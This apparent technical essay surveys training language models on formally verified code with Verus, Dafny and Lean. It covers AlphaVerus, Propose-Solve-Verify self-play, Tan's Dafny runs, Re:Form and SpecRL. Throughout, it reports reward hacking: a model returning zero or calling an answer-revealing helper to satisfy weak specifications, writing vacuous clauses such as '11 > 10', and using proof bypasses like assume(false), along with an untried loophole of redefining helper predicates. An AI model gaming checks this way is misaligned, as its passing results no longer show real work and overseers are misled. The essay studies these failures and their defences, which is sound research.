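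AlphaVerus needs the critique stage because the model translates the specification too, and a bad translation can make the proof easy. Simple rules reject programs that contain `assume(false)`, a line that makes Verus treat a contradiction as true and therefore accept anything. A model also compares each translation with the original. Another check has a model try to satisfy the translated specification with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty array. If Verus accepts that program, AlphaVerus discards the specification.

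With the examples collected this way, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote verified solutions to 33% of the tasks in a Verus version of HumanEval.

### One round of training

Wilf and colleagues started from 274 of these translated specifications, a set called Dafny2Verus, and a much smaller model, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder. One of their examples, slightly adapted here, specifies a function that finds the largest number in a list:

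```
fn largest(v: &Vec<i32>) -> (m: i32)
  requires v.len() > 0
  ensures
    forall|i: int| 0 <= i < v.len() ==> v[i] <= m,
    exists|i: int| 0 <= i < v.len() && v[i] == m
```

The precondition excludes empty lists. The postcondition requires that no element be larger than m and that m be one of the elements. A round of training has six steps:

1. The solver writes ten programs for each specification, including the annotations that the proof needs.
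2. Verus accepts or rejects each program.
3. The system calculates the specification's pass rate, r = (v₁ + … + v₁₀)/10, where v_j is 1 if Verus accepted program j and 0 otherwise. The specification is easy if r is at least 0.8, medium if r is at least 0.2 but below 0.8, hard if r is above 0 but below 0.2, and impossible if r is 0.
4. The system fine-tunes the original model on the accepted programs, using at most one per specification. The result is the solver for the next round.
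5. The proposer, a model whose weights stay fixed, receives 12 specifications with their difficulty labels and writes a new one at a requested level. A quarter of the requests go to each of the four levels.
6. The system removes duplicates and specifications that don't compile, then adds the rest to the pool.

Suppose the pool holds four specifications and the solver gets these results:

| Specification | Programs accepted | Pass rate | Label | Programs used for training |
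|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the largest element | 9 of 10 | 0.9 | easy | 1 |
| Reverse a list | 5 of 10 | 0.5 | medium | 1 |
| Sort a list | 1 of 10 | 0.1 | hard | 1 |
| Insert into a balanced tree | 0 of 10 | 0 | impossible | 0 |

The solver trains on three programs, and the one successful sort counts as much as the nine successes on the easiest task. If the proposer then writes 4,000 specifications, the average rates in the paper imply that about 1,800 will be distinct and about 860 of those will compile. The solver attempts those 860 in the next round, along with the original four.

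The difficulty labels are noisy. With ten attempts, "hard" means exactly one program passed. If the solver's true success rate on a specification is 10%, it gets exactly one success only 39% of the time. It gets none 35% of the time, which makes the specification look impossible, and at least two 26% of the time. The proposer also controls difficulty only loosely. Specifications it wrote as easy had an average pass rate of 0.55, medium ones 0.45, and hard ones 0.36.

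### Results for a 3-billion-parameter model

Wilf and colleagues tested the method in two settings. In the transfer setting, training started from Dafny2Verus, and the test tasks came from Verus versions of MBPP (78 tasks) and HumanEval (85 functions). In the other, training started from the test tasks' own specifications, without human-written solutions. The table shows how often the first attempt verified.

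| Test tasks | Training started from | AlphaVerus prompting | Fine-tuning without new specifications | Propose, Solve, Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny2Verus | the test specifications | 24.06% | 34.46% | 65.63% |
| MBPP | the test specifications | 6.48% | 3.83% | 36.78% |
| HumanEval | the test specifications | 7.24% | 5.56% | 19.07% |
| MBPP | Dafny2Verus | 6.48% | 10.99% | 25.25% |
| HumanEval | Dafny2Verus | 7.24% | 10.99% | 16.18% |

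AlphaVerus prompting gives the model 50 worked examples, with no training or tree search. The fine-tuning baseline uses the same training loop without the proposer.

The paper's headline figure, an improvement of up to 9.6 times, comes from the second row, where the baseline did worse than prompting alone. That baseline probably had very few programs to learn from, because there were only 78 specifications and the model rarely solves them. The fourth row, where the method improves on fine-tuning by a factor of 2.3, is a better guide to how it would do on new tasks.

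The advantage also shrinks when the model gets more attempts. With ten attempts, Propose, Solve, Verify solves 80.06% of Dafny2Verus, compared with 63.40% for the baseline. On HumanEval in the transfer setting, it solves 23.13% and the baseline solves 20.02%. In part, training makes the model succeed reliably at tasks it could already solve occasionally.

Proposing more specifications helped in most cases. Raising the number per round from 4,000 to 32,000 increased the first-attempt score on Dafny2Verus from 59.5% to 74.3%, and on MBPP in the transfer setting from 21.8% to 32.0%. The HumanEval score stayed at about 14% in that setting. Spreading the specifications over several rounds also helped. With 1,000 new specifications in total, the Dafny2Verus score was 42.3% after five rounds, compared with 21.0% when they were all proposed in one round.

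The fine-tuning baseline had far fewer problems to attempt and so used less computing power, which may explain some of the gap. An ablation gives cleaner evidence that the verifier matters. Wilf and colleagues kept the proposer but trained the solver on all its solutions, whether or not Verus accepted them. The first-attempt score fell from 65.63% to 31.82% on Dafny2Verus, from 25.25% to 11.31% on MBPP and from 16.18% to 7.75% on HumanEval. These scores are about the same as the baseline's or worse, so the extra specifications did not help without a check on the solutions.

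Other parts of the method mattered less. Removing the difficulty labels lowered the Dafny2Verus score to 60.16%, and always showing the proposer the same examples lowered it to 54.95%.

The ablation compares verification with no check at all. The paper doesn't include a run that keeps programs if they pass example tests, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit requires a proof.

### Correct programs that Verus rejects

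If Verus accepts a program, the program meets its specification on every permitted input, assuming that no bug in Verus or its underlying solver affects the result. A rejection is much weaker evidence, because Verus can also reject correct programs. A theorem Henry Rice published in 1953 implies that no general tool can accept every correct program and reject every wrong one. In practice, Verus usually rejects a correct program because an annotation is missing, such as the invariant that the division loop in the first section needed.

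Suppose Verus accepts three of a solver's ten programs and rejects seven, of which two are correct but lack an invariant and five are wrong. GRPO would give all seven rejected programs an advantage of −0.65. Wilf and colleagues avoid this with rejection fine-tuning, which trains only on accepted programs. This doesn't directly penalize the two correct programs that were rejected, but it can still make them less likely, because raising the probability of accepted programs leaves less for others.

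If a program lacked a necessary invariant, GRPO would penalize the whole answer, discouraging the correct code around the missing line. It would do the same when the proof is adequate but the solver runs out of time. The penalty might still teach the model to finish its proofs, which are part of the task. Wilf and colleagues didn't train a version with GRPO, so their choice not to use it rests on the concern about discouraging correct code, not on a comparison.

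### Specifications that ask for too little

Before the solver sees a proposed specification, the system checks it with a placeholder program that Verus trusts without checking. This establishes that the specification is well formed, for example that it uses numbers where it needs numbers, but not that it is worth solving or even solvable. A postcondition requiring m to be larger than itself would pass. Such a specification wastes only computing time, because no program will verify and the solver will learn nothing from it.

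A specification that is too weak does more harm. If the proposer left out the second condition for `largest`, a program that always returned 2,147,483,647, the highest signed 32-bit integer, would verify. Nearly every attempt might succeed, so the specification would get the same "easy" label as a worthwhile easy problem. The solver would then train on the trivial program, and the proposer might receive the specification as an example to learn from.

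The paper's illustration may have this fault. It contrasts the three sorting tests from the first section with a formal specification. The caption describes the postcondition as requiring that the vector be sorted, but doesn't mention keeping the input's elements. If sortedness is all it requires, a program that always produces an empty vector would pass verification, though it would fail the tests. Verification would still catch the list-reversing program, which passes the tests.

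In *AlgoVeri*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a way to look for such omissions. For some of the harder tasks in their benchmark, they proved in Lean that removing any one condition from the specification would allow unintended behaviour. For example, a sorting specification that doesn't require the output to have the same elements as the input accepts any sorted list.

During self-play, a weak specification does harm less directly than a weak test. The solver sees the specification, and the trivial program correctly satisfies it. A model invented the task, so nobody intended anything different. The harm would come later, when a person writes an incomplete specification for a function called `sort` and expects the model to infer the rest. Training has rewarded the model for satisfying specifications exactly as written, much as weak postconditions rewarded constant outputs in the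 Dafny run that Tan describes.

AlphaVerus, which produced the starting set, searches for trivial solutions, and this would catch many weak specifications. Wilf and colleagues describe no such search for the specifications their proposer writes, and they don't report how many were trivial. Most were probably of some use, since training on them improved results on MBPP and HumanEval. In a plain-language summary, Wilf and colleagues suggest that AI could teach itself in any field where mathematics can check correctness, though their own loop uses proofs only to check solutions and doesn't test whether the specifications are worth solving.

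### How often current systems prove code correct

Published success rates for verified code mix two tasks. In one, a system receives a specification and writes both the program and its proof, as the solver does here. In the other, it also receives a correct program and writes only the proof.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, tested nine models on writing both. Each model had five attempts on most tasks and saw the verifier's errors between attempts. Zhao and colleagues later set harder tasks and allowed 15 rounds of repair. Their tasks covered 77 classical algorithms, with equivalent specifications in three languages.

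| Tasks and models | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vericoding, best single model | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| Vericoding, solved by at least one of nine models | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |
| Classical algorithms, Gemini 3 Flash | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |

Some of the vericoding successes are weaker than they appear. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of them and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that a model had translated poorly from another language.

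Zhao and colleagues added a model to judge whether each verified program did what the task description asked. In Dafny, 55.8% of Gemini 3 Flash's answers verified, but only 40.3% also passed this check. The verified programs that failed it either bypassed the proof, such as by assuming a contradiction, or implemented a simpler algorithm than the one requested. A rule can block the bypasses, but the simpler algorithms had valid proofs because the specifications described the result and not the method.

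Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, tested both tasks with a system that revises its answer up to 20 times using Dafny's error messages. It verified 92.7% of the programs in DafnyBench, which supplies the program and the specification and asks only for the missing invariants and assertions. Breen and colleagues report a 6.5-point improvement over the best earlier result, but the margin is smaller if the comparison includes the 89% that Bursuc and colleagues reported for Claude Opus 4.1. On 250 competition problems where the system also had to write the program, it succeeded on 56.4%, compared with 11.6% for a single attempt by GPT-5.5. It solved 28% of the hardest 50.

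Breen and colleagues also ran the verified programs for the easy and medium problems on the original competition tests. Of 127 programs, 38 passed, 83 ran out of time and 6 ran out of memory. None failed because of a wrong answer, which is what a proof against a good specification should achieve. Some of the slowness came from converting Dafny to Python, but the specifications also didn't limit running time. A slow, simple program is often easier to prove correct than a fast one, so a reward based only on verification can favour slow programs.

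Models have improved fastest at writing proofs for existing code. In May, *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of about 1,000 competition problems in Rust, found that the best model could write a working program for 97.51% of the problems but a Verus proof for only 13.82%. Five months later, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported proofs for all the problems. The team translated the programs and specifications into Lean, which produced 1,325 theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved every one. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole run cost $1,792. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a smaller model, proved the 50 theorems that had taken Opus longest, even at its lowest effort setting.

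Translation could have weakened a specification, so Serbanuta and colleagues ran the translations against the benchmark's correct and deliberately wrong outputs. This validated 658 of the 1,007 specifications. The rest didn't suit that kind of test and were reviewed instead, partly by sampling. The reviews found no weakened specification.

They also tried the benchmark's own Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. Opus 5.5 proved 18 on its first attempt and 49 within ten attempts. Those reference proofs had been public since May, so the model may have seen some of them, whereas no Lean proofs of the theorems existed before.

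All 50 programs were correct, so a reward based on one attempt would have produced 32 false negatives, compared with only one if the reward allowed ten attempts. This suggests that most rejections of correct programs come from unfinished proofs rather than limits on what Verus can prove. A developer can reduce these rejections by using a better model or by letting the model revise its proofs before assigning the reward.

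Proving programs correct is still not routine. In *AutoSpec*, Li and Wang (2026) gave eight coding agents 159 Rust programs with hand-written specifications, many of which involve known mathematical theorems. With at most 100 tool calls per program, Opus 5.5 proved 73.0% of all the programs and half of the larger ones. The next best agent, GPT-6 Sol, proved 18.9%, although it had proved all ten theorems in a VeriContest sample at every effort setting but the lowest. Many of the *AutoSpec* proofs cover an idealised version of the program, because Li and Wang replaced floating-point numbers with exact ones and most fixed-size integers with unlimited ones. A program with a valid proof could therefore still give a wrong answer because of rounding or overflow.

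If a developer ran Propose, Solve, Verify with a model as strong as Opus 5.5, most VeriContest specifications would count as easy, and the model would learn little from them. To improve further, it would need harder specifications, like the ones Li and Wang wrote by hand. A proposer could write them, but it would need a check for trivial solutions and better control over difficulty than the proposer in this experiment had. Models could also write them from task descriptions, a skill that Agarwal and colleagues test.

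## A Dafny training run in which the model exploited weak specifications

Tan trained a small model on Dafny tasks, including some with specifications that a trivial program could satisfy. The model's average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581, and Tan then read some of the programs it was writing. One returned zero for every input, and another called a function that came with the task and already computed the answer.

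### The tasks and the reward

The tasks came from the vericoding benchmark, which Tan co-wrote with Bursuc and colleagues. They were originally exercises in APPS, a collection of Python programming problems described in English. A language model translated each exercise into a Dafny specification, and a model acting as a judge screened the translations. Tan used 618 tasks for training and held back 265 for validation. The total, 883, equals the number of APPS specifications in the benchmark before its checks removed 206, so the training run probably included tasks that the benchmark's experiments left out.

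Each prompt contained the English description, the Dafny specification, any helper functions the specification used, and an empty method to fill in. Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and some later refinements, and the model wrote eight programs per task. The run lasted 500 steps, about 13 passes through the training tasks, and called Dafny about 200,000 times.

Dafny first built each program without verifying it, then ran its verifier on the ones that built. A program earned 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it built but didn't verify, and 0 otherwise. The partial credit gave the model something to learn from at the start, when it almost never wrote a program that verified.

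GRPO can make a tenth of the full reward a strong incentive. Suppose one program in a group of eight builds without verifying and the other seven don't build. The program that builds gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had verified, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between 0.1 and 1. Building alone earns a smaller advantage than verifying only when another program in the group verifies.

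### What an average reward of 0.581 means

The average reward on the validation tasks rose from 0.022 before training to a best value of 0.581 at step 430. The thesis's abstract gives these figures as 2.2% and 58.1%, which look like rates of verified programs but include the partial credit. If a fraction v of the programs verify and a fraction b only build, the average reward is

R = v + 0.1 · b

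Since v and b can't add up to more than 1, v must lie between (R − 0.1)/0.9 and R. An average of 0.581 means 53.4% to 58.1% of the programs verified. For the untrained model, the range is 0% to 2.2%.

Partial credit therefore explains little of the increase. By step 430, more than half of the model's programs came with valid proofs. Gemini 2.5 Flash verified 36.9% of the benchmark's 677 APPS tasks with up to five attempts at each, while Tan's much smaller model had only one. Some of the lead held by Tan's model may be real skill, since Gemini had no special training on such tasks, but the score also depends on what the specifications required.

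### Returning zero and calling the answer

Tan logged the model's programs for five validation tasks at every checkpoint. As training went on, the programs became very short and settled into templates that hardly changed. Two of the five tasks show why. The first, Cowbell Packing, appears to come from a competition problem that asks for the smallest box size with which k boxes can hold n cowbells, at most two to a box. With shortened names, the specification and the model's program were:

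```
method solve(n: int, k: int, L: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  requires ValidInput(n, k, L)
  ensures r >= 0
{ r := 0; }
```

The postcondition requires only that the result not be negative, so zero satisfies it. A faithful postcondition would require that the boxes can hold the bells at the returned size but not at any smaller size.

The other task asks for the area that remains of a farm:

```
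function RemainingArea(a: int, b: int): int
  requires ValidDimensions(a, b)
{ a * b - a - b + 1 }

method solve(a: int, b: int) returns (r: int)
  requires ValidDimensions(a, b)
  ensures r == RemainingArea(a, b) && r >= 0
{ r := RemainingArea(a, b); }
```

The formula gives the area left in an a-by-b field after removing one strip of width 1 in each direction, so a 3-by-4 field leaves 6. The specification needs the formula to define the right answer, but provides it as an ordinary function that the program can call. Tan calls this specification leakage. In other tasks, a predicate (a function that returns true or false) revealed the answer, and the model only had to branch on it.

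Five tasks out of 265 are enough to show that the model did this, but not how often, and Tan presents the inspection as a diagnosis rather than a survey. The benchmark paper gives some evidence of leaks in other tasks. To illustrate near-duplicates, Bursuc and colleagues print two other APPS tasks that ask how many numbers in a range are divisible by a given number, and both come with a function that counts those numbers.

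Measuring the problem would have required a second, more reliable score for every program. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes such an experiment, which used deliberately weakened checkers to train a 4-billion-parameter model and an exact checker to score every answer. In every repetition, training on one of the weakened checkers led to a lower true score than training on the exact one, and the model exploited another weakened checker even more. APPS exercises come with example tests, so running Tan's verified programs on those tests would have given a rough second score, and the program that returns zero would presumably have failed.

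Weak specifications also attract more of the training than their number suggests. With a reward of 0 or 1, GRPO learns only from groups with mixed results. If each of K programs verifies with probability p, Tan gives the probability of a mixed group as

1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K

Suppose the untrained model satisfies a weak specification with one program in ten and a demanding one with one program in a thousand. With eight programs per group, the weak specification produces a useful comparison in 57% of groups and the demanding one in 0.8%. Early in training, the model would learn about verification almost entirely from tasks whose specifications were easy to satisfy.

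### Why the checks for cheating did not help

Tan had expected the model to cheat either by editing the specification, for example by replacing a postcondition with `true`, or by disabling verification. It could disable verification with the annotation `{:verify false}` or with `assume false`, which lets Dafny prove anything. The reward program therefore compared the `requires` and `ensures` clauses in the finished file with the originals and searched for commands that bypass the proof. Code that failed either check received a reward of 0.

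Neither check applies to the two examples, because the model left both specifications unchanged and both proofs are valid. Tan also defines a "hack rate", the share of verified programs in which the model changed the specification or used a forbidden command. Under this definition, returning zero for Cowbell Packing counts as a success and not a hack.

The checks were still necessary, because a model that can change its own specification can earn the reward more easily by weakening it. In *Re:Form* (2025), a model that wrote specifications for existing code learned to write weak ones, because it earned a reward if Dafny accepted them.

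The comparison of clauses may also have missed changes to the helper functions they mention, since Tan describes it as covering only the clauses themselves. A model could then have left `requires ValidInput(n, k, L)` untouched and redefined `ValidInput` to be false for every input, which would make any method verify. Tan reports no case of this. In later runs, the model could fill in only marked sections of the file, which makes such a change harder.

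### Is calling a supplied function cheating?

Tan counts both examples as specification hacking, but they are different failures. The program that returns zero for Cowbell Packing is wrong, yet it earned the reward. The prompt described the real task in English, so the model had enough information to know that zero was not the answer. This makes it a clearer case of specification hacking than a trivial solution in Wilf and colleagues' self-play, where the specification was the only statement of the task.

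The farm program, by contrast, returns the right area for every permitted input, so it would satisfy the person who asked for it. A reviewer would probably prefer its call to an existing function over a second copy of that function's formula. Bursuc and colleagues take a similar view of their benchmark. They expect models to use whatever a specification reveals, and they place the responsibility on its writer. They argue that tasks with faulty specifications are still valid, "just different tasks than originally intended".

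The farm task is a poor exercise because the model can earn the full reward by finding the function named in the postcondition and returning its value, a habit that is useless when a specification doesn't contain such a function. The proof establishes only that the function's value equals itself, so if the translator had left out the "+ 1", the program would return 5 for the 3-by-4 field and still verify. A GPU kernel that copies its reference program has the same weakness. It seems fairer to blame the task than the model, but training on many such tasks would still produce a model that is worse at programming than its reward suggests.

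Marking the function as ghost code would partly fix this. Ghost code exists only for verification and is removed when the program compiles, so ordinary code can't refer to it, as the Viper Project's *Ghost Code and pure Functions* explains in a tutorial on a verifier for the language Go. Dafny also has ghost functions, and it would reject the call if `RemainingArea` were one. The model could still copy the formula into its own program, and for a task this simple the formula is the whole solution.

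A stronger remedy is to write specifications that no program can execute. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 161 tasks in Lean, illustrates this with the Fibonacci numbers. A specification written as a recursive calculation would give the model code to copy. The benchmark's specification instead defines a relation between positions and values using three rules: position 0 has the value 0, position 1 has the value 1, and if two neighbouring positions have the values f₁ and f₂, the next has the value f₁ + f₂. These determine every correct answer, but the model still has to write its own function and prove that the function follows the rules.

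Some tasks don't allow this separation. Thakur and colleagues give the example of MD5, a standard method for computing a short fingerprint of a file. The only way to specify the right fingerprint is to describe the calculation, so the specification resembles the program.

### Filtering the tasks

Tan's main remedy was to choose better tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each Dafny task in the full benchmark from 0 to 3 on difficulty, how faithfully the specification matched the English description, and how much of the solution it leaked. Tan kept tasks that scored at least 2 for faithfulness and at least 1 for difficulty, and tolerated some leakage. This left 1,149 of the 2,334 tasks, 919 for training and 230 for testing.

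The APPS tasks did worst, with only 196 of 677 (29%) surviving, compared with 58% of the tasks from other sources. The same APPS tasks had scored 97.7 out of 100 on the benchmark's own quality metrics. That score penalises faults such as placeholder values and near-duplicates, but not postconditions that are too weak.

Tan then retrained the 7-billion-parameter model on the filtered tasks. The table compares the two runs, with the range of verified programs calculated from the formula above.

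| Run | Checkpoint | Average reward on held-out tasks | Programs that could have verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | Before training | 0.022 | 0–2.2% |
| Original tasks | Best | 0.581 | 53.4–58.1% |
| Original tasks | Final | 0.539 | 48.8–53.9% |
| Filtered tasks | Before training | 0.003 | 0–0.3% |
| Filtered tasks | Best | 0.247 | 16.3–24.7% |
| Filtered tasks | Final | 0.097 | 0–9.7% |

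Tan interprets the lower rewards as a sign that the reward had become more accurate. That is probably part of the explanation, but the drop from 0.581 to 0.247 doesn't measure how much of the earlier reward came from weak specifications. The filter also removed the easiest tasks, and Tan added tasks from seven other sources and changed the required answer format. Testing the first model on the faithful tasks from its own validation set would have been a more direct comparison.

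The final value of 0.097 is also suspicious. A model that always wrote programs that build but don't verify would average 0.1. The training reward had fallen to 0.090 by then, so the model may have mostly stopped writing programs that verify and been earning only the partial credit for building. In the first run, Tan did observe the model converging on templates that build. Other mixtures would give the same average, such as 5% of programs verifying and 47% only building, and the published averages don't distinguish between them.

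If the model did settle on writing programs that build but don't verify, GRPO would have had trouble changing that. When all eight programs in a group build and none verifies, every reward is 0.1, so the group produces no update. Partial credit helped the model start learning, but it also made it possible for learning to stall at this stage.

### Four attempts instead of one

In Tan's last training run, the model had up to four attempts at each task. After a failure, the next prompt contained the original task, the failed program and Dafny's error messages. Success on the first attempt earned a reward of 1, and each further attempt multiplied the reward by 0.75, so success on the fourth earned about 0.42. Editing the specification or bypassing the proof now brought a penalty of 0.5 instead of earning nothing.

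The thesis's abstract reports that this "improves the verified pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%". The two figures come from different models and measure different things. The 9.7% is the 7-billion-parameter model's final average reward, including partial credit, with one attempt per task. The 31.1% is the share of tasks that a 30-billion-parameter model verified within four attempts. Tan acknowledges that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra attempts.

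The larger model's own results before and after training are a better guide.

| Measure on held-out tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in an invalid format | about 70% | 1–2% |
| Answers that build | about 5% | about 67% |
| Answers that verify | 1–2% | about 10% |
| Tasks verified within four attempts | 5.4% | 31.1% |

The share of tasks verified rose almost sixfold, partly because the model learned to answer in the required format, which it usually got wrong before training.

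The model did not learn to repair its programs. It had up to four tries in each of 320 logged attempts at validation tasks, and it produced a verified program in 90 of them, 87 on the first try. Only 3 of the 233 attempts that failed at first succeeded later. During training, 14 of 558 such attempts succeeded later, and in more than half of the 558 the model responded to the error messages with an empty or nearly empty program. Tan found a few real repairs. In one, the task was to find the largest element of an array, and the model strengthened a loop invariant until Dafny could prove the result.

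Tan does not estimate how many of the verified tasks still had a weak or leaky specification, so the 31.1% also depends on how well the filter worked.

### A model's judgement in front of a formal reward

In the filtered runs, Claude Opus 4.5's ratings of whether specifications matched their tasks decided which proofs counted towards the reward. The reward therefore still depended on a language model's opinion, which a verifier is meant to replace with proof. Tan concludes that the choice of training tasks is part of the reward.

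Using a model in this way is safer than using it to score the answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the reward rose sharply during training, but scores from a panel of reference judges improved much less and levelled off. A stronger judge, which agreed with the panel 92% of the time, reduced the exploitation but did not end it. When a judge scores answers during training, the model can try different answers until it finds ones the judge wrongly accepts. Tan's judge finished its ratings before training began, so the model's answers could not affect them.

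The model can still find and exploit weak specifications that the judge missed. Suppose 300 of 1,000 specifications are weak, and a judge removes 90% of them along with 10% of the faithful ones. That leaves 30 weak specifications and 630 faithful ones, so fewer than 5% of those remaining are weak. If the model satisfies all the weak specifications but only a tenth of the faithful ones, it earns rewards on 93 tasks, and about a third of those rewards come from weak specifications. That share rises when the faithful tasks are harder, because the model earns fewer rewards from them.

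One judge may not be enough. When Bursuc and colleagues built the benchmark, they used a model to screen the APPS specifications, and it failed to reject the one for Cowbell Packing. Tan's judge is a newer model and answers more specific questions, but the thesis doesn't compare its ratings with a person's. Having someone check even 50 of the accepted specifications would give a rough error rate.

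People could write the specifications instead, but this is slow. Thakur and colleagues' annotators spent an average of 25 minutes writing each one and another 15 reviewing it. At that rate, one person would need about 590 hours, or nearly 15 working weeks, to cover Tan's original 883 tasks. That is feasible for a set of this size, but much less so for the far larger sets that developers might want for training.

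Human review doesn't catch everything either. Bursuc and colleagues found a gap in one of the *CLEVER* specifications, for a function that should sort a list and remove duplicates. The specification requires the result to be in order, and it requires that a number is in the result exactly when it is in the input and occurs once in the result. An empty list meets both requirements, since no number is in it and so none occurs in it once. So does any ordered selection of distinct numbers from the input. A model exploited the gap by returning the empty list and proving that it met the specification. The fix is to require separately that the result contains the same numbers as the input and that none occurs twice. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), a later audit using the same benchmark, also had to correct this specification.

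A search for trivial solutions, like the one in AlphaVerus, could have caught the simplest faults before training. For each of the 883 specifications, the search could try ten trivial programs, such as one that returns zero and one that calls the function named in the postcondition and returns its result. This would take fewer than 9,000 calls to Dafny, under 5% of the number made in the training run. Huang and colleagues use a more systematic test of this kind as part of a reward for writing specifications.

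## Re:Form and SpecRL: rewarding models for writing specifications

The model Tan trained received specifications and exploited them by writing trivial programs. Re:Form and SpecRL reverse the task by giving a model a finished Dafny program with its annotations removed. The model then writes the preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants without changing the code.

These specifications matter to the rest of a verified system because Dafny checks one method at a time. When a method calls another, Dafny uses only the called method's specification, not its code. Suppose a method returns the largest element of an array, but its postcondition requires only that the result be at least as large as every element. Dafny then cannot prove that a caller receives a number from the array, although it always does.

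Verification alone is a poor reward for this task. The postcondition `ensures true` passes for every program that clears Dafny's separate checks for faults such as endless loops, and the precondition `requires false` avoids even those checks because it permits no inputs. An empty specification gets the same reward as a complete one and is easier to verify, because each meaningful clause adds something Dafny might fail to prove.

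### A reward for beating a reference

*Re:Form*, a 2025 project published in a journal in 2026, used such a reward. The researchers built about 20,000 annotated Dafny programs, most of them translated from Python. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the translation and wrote the reference specifications, with up to ten rounds of repair until Dafny accepted the result. People only spot-checked the output, so the reference specifications could be too weak.

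The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 3,000 of these programs, then trained them with GRPO on another 4,500. The first version of the reward gave credit for valid syntax and for passing verification. The models learned to leave out clauses that were hard to prove and to add meaningless ones. The postconditions for one program included `11 > 10` and `"abc" == "abc"`.

The researchers then added a third part, which a specification earns by being at least as strong as Claude's reference. If P and Q are the model's precondition and postcondition, Dafny has to prove two statements:

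P_ref ⇒ P

P_ref ⇒ (Q ⇒ Q_ref)

The first test requires the model's specification to permit every input that the reference permits. The second requires that, on those inputs, any result that satisfies the model's postcondition also satisfy the reference's. An impossible postcondition such as `ensures false` would pass both tests, because a false statement implies everything, so the program must also pass verification.

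The table gives results for the smallest and largest models on 512 held-out programs, with one attempt at each.

| Model and training | Verified | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, fine-tuning only | 33.6% | 18.0% |
| 0.5 billion, syntax and verification rewards | 92.8% | 20.7% |
| 0.5 billion, reference reward added | 65.8% | 30.1% |
| 14 billion, fine-tuning only | 62.9% | 34.2% |
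| 14 billion, syntax and verification rewards | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| 14 billion, reference reward added | 85.9% | 55.3% |

With the first reward, the smallest model passed verification as often as one 28 times its size, but its specifications matched the reference much less often, so the verification rate no longer measured skill. Adding the reference reward lowered that rate but produced many more useful specifications.

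One of the programs searches a square grid for a princess, marked "p". Claude's reference specification requires the grid to contain a princess and the returned position to be hers. The model trained for verification wrote a specification requiring only that each coordinate lie between −1 and the last row or column. The model trained with the reference reward wrote one that also covers grids without a princess, for which the program returns (−1, −1). The paper calls this specification strictly stronger than the reference, but as printed it isn't. It has one condition for when both coordinates are −1 and another for when neither is, but none for when only one is, so it allows (−1, 3) on a grid that contains a princess.

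A harder benchmark, DafnyComp, chains together several functions from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises. Claude also wrote the references for this benchmark. On 300 of its programs, the 14-billion-parameter model verified 14.0% after reinforcement learning, compared with 8.3% after fine-tuning alone and 2.7% for Claude, which here had a single attempt. The trained model's specifications were at least as strong as the reference for 7.7% of the programs, up from 4.7%. That is about 23 programs instead of 14, which the paper describes as a relative gain of 63.8%, and some of the difference could be chance.

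The reference reward nearly eliminated empty specifications, but weak ones remained common. The researchers examined 115 failures of a 3-billion-parameter model trained with this reward and classed 60 as too weak, 51 as impossible to verify and 4 as trivial.

### Running the program and altering its outputs

A reference also limits what a model can learn, because a specification that is already as strong as the reference earns nothing more for improving. Huang and colleagues avoid this in SpecRL, which they released in April 2026, by comparing specifications with the program's own behaviour:

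1. A language model proposes about five inputs for the program, including edge cases.
2. The system runs the program on each input and records the output.
3. The language model proposes about three wrong outputs for each input, chosen so that a weak specification might accept them. The programs are deterministic, so each altered pair of input and output is impossible.
4. Another model looks for weaknesses that these pairs would miss, and the system adds more pairs to cover them.
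5. During training, the model being trained writes eight specifications for a program. For each one that verifies, the system calculates what share of the impossible pairs it rejects.

The first four steps happen once, before training. They produced 58,256 pairs for 5,002 programs and cost about $250.

The paper illustrates the score with a program that returns the largest element of an array of non-negative whole numbers, or −1 if the array is empty. A weaker specification for it is:

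```
requires a.Length > 0
ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> m >= a[k]
```

A stronger one drops the precondition and requires the result to be in the array:

```
ensures a.Length > 0 ==> m in a[..]
ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> m >= a[k]
```

Both verify. The table checks them against four impossible pairs.

| Input | Real output | Altered output | Weaker specification | Stronger specification |
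|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14 | accepts, as no element is larger | rejects, as 14 is not in the array |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 100 | accepts, as no element is larger | rejects, as 100 is not in the array |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 3 | rejects, as 5 is larger | rejects, as 5 is larger |
| [] | −1 | 99 | accepts, as the precondition excludes this input | accepts, as neither condition restricts an empty array |

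The weaker specification scores 1/4 and the stronger one scores 3/4. Adding `ensures a.Length == 0 ==> m == -1` to the stronger one would make it reject the last pair too, raising its score to 4/4.

The full reward gives 0.05 for output that contains Dafny code, 0.15 more if the code compiles, 0.30 more if it verifies, and up to 0.50 for the share of pairs rejected. The three specifications therefore score 0.625, 0.875 and 1. Suppose a group of eight contains five copies of the weakest, two of the middle one and one of the complete one. If the reward stopped at verification, all eight would score 0.5, so their advantages would be zero and GRPO would have no training signal. With the full reward, the advantages are −0.75, +0.96 and +1.82, respectively.

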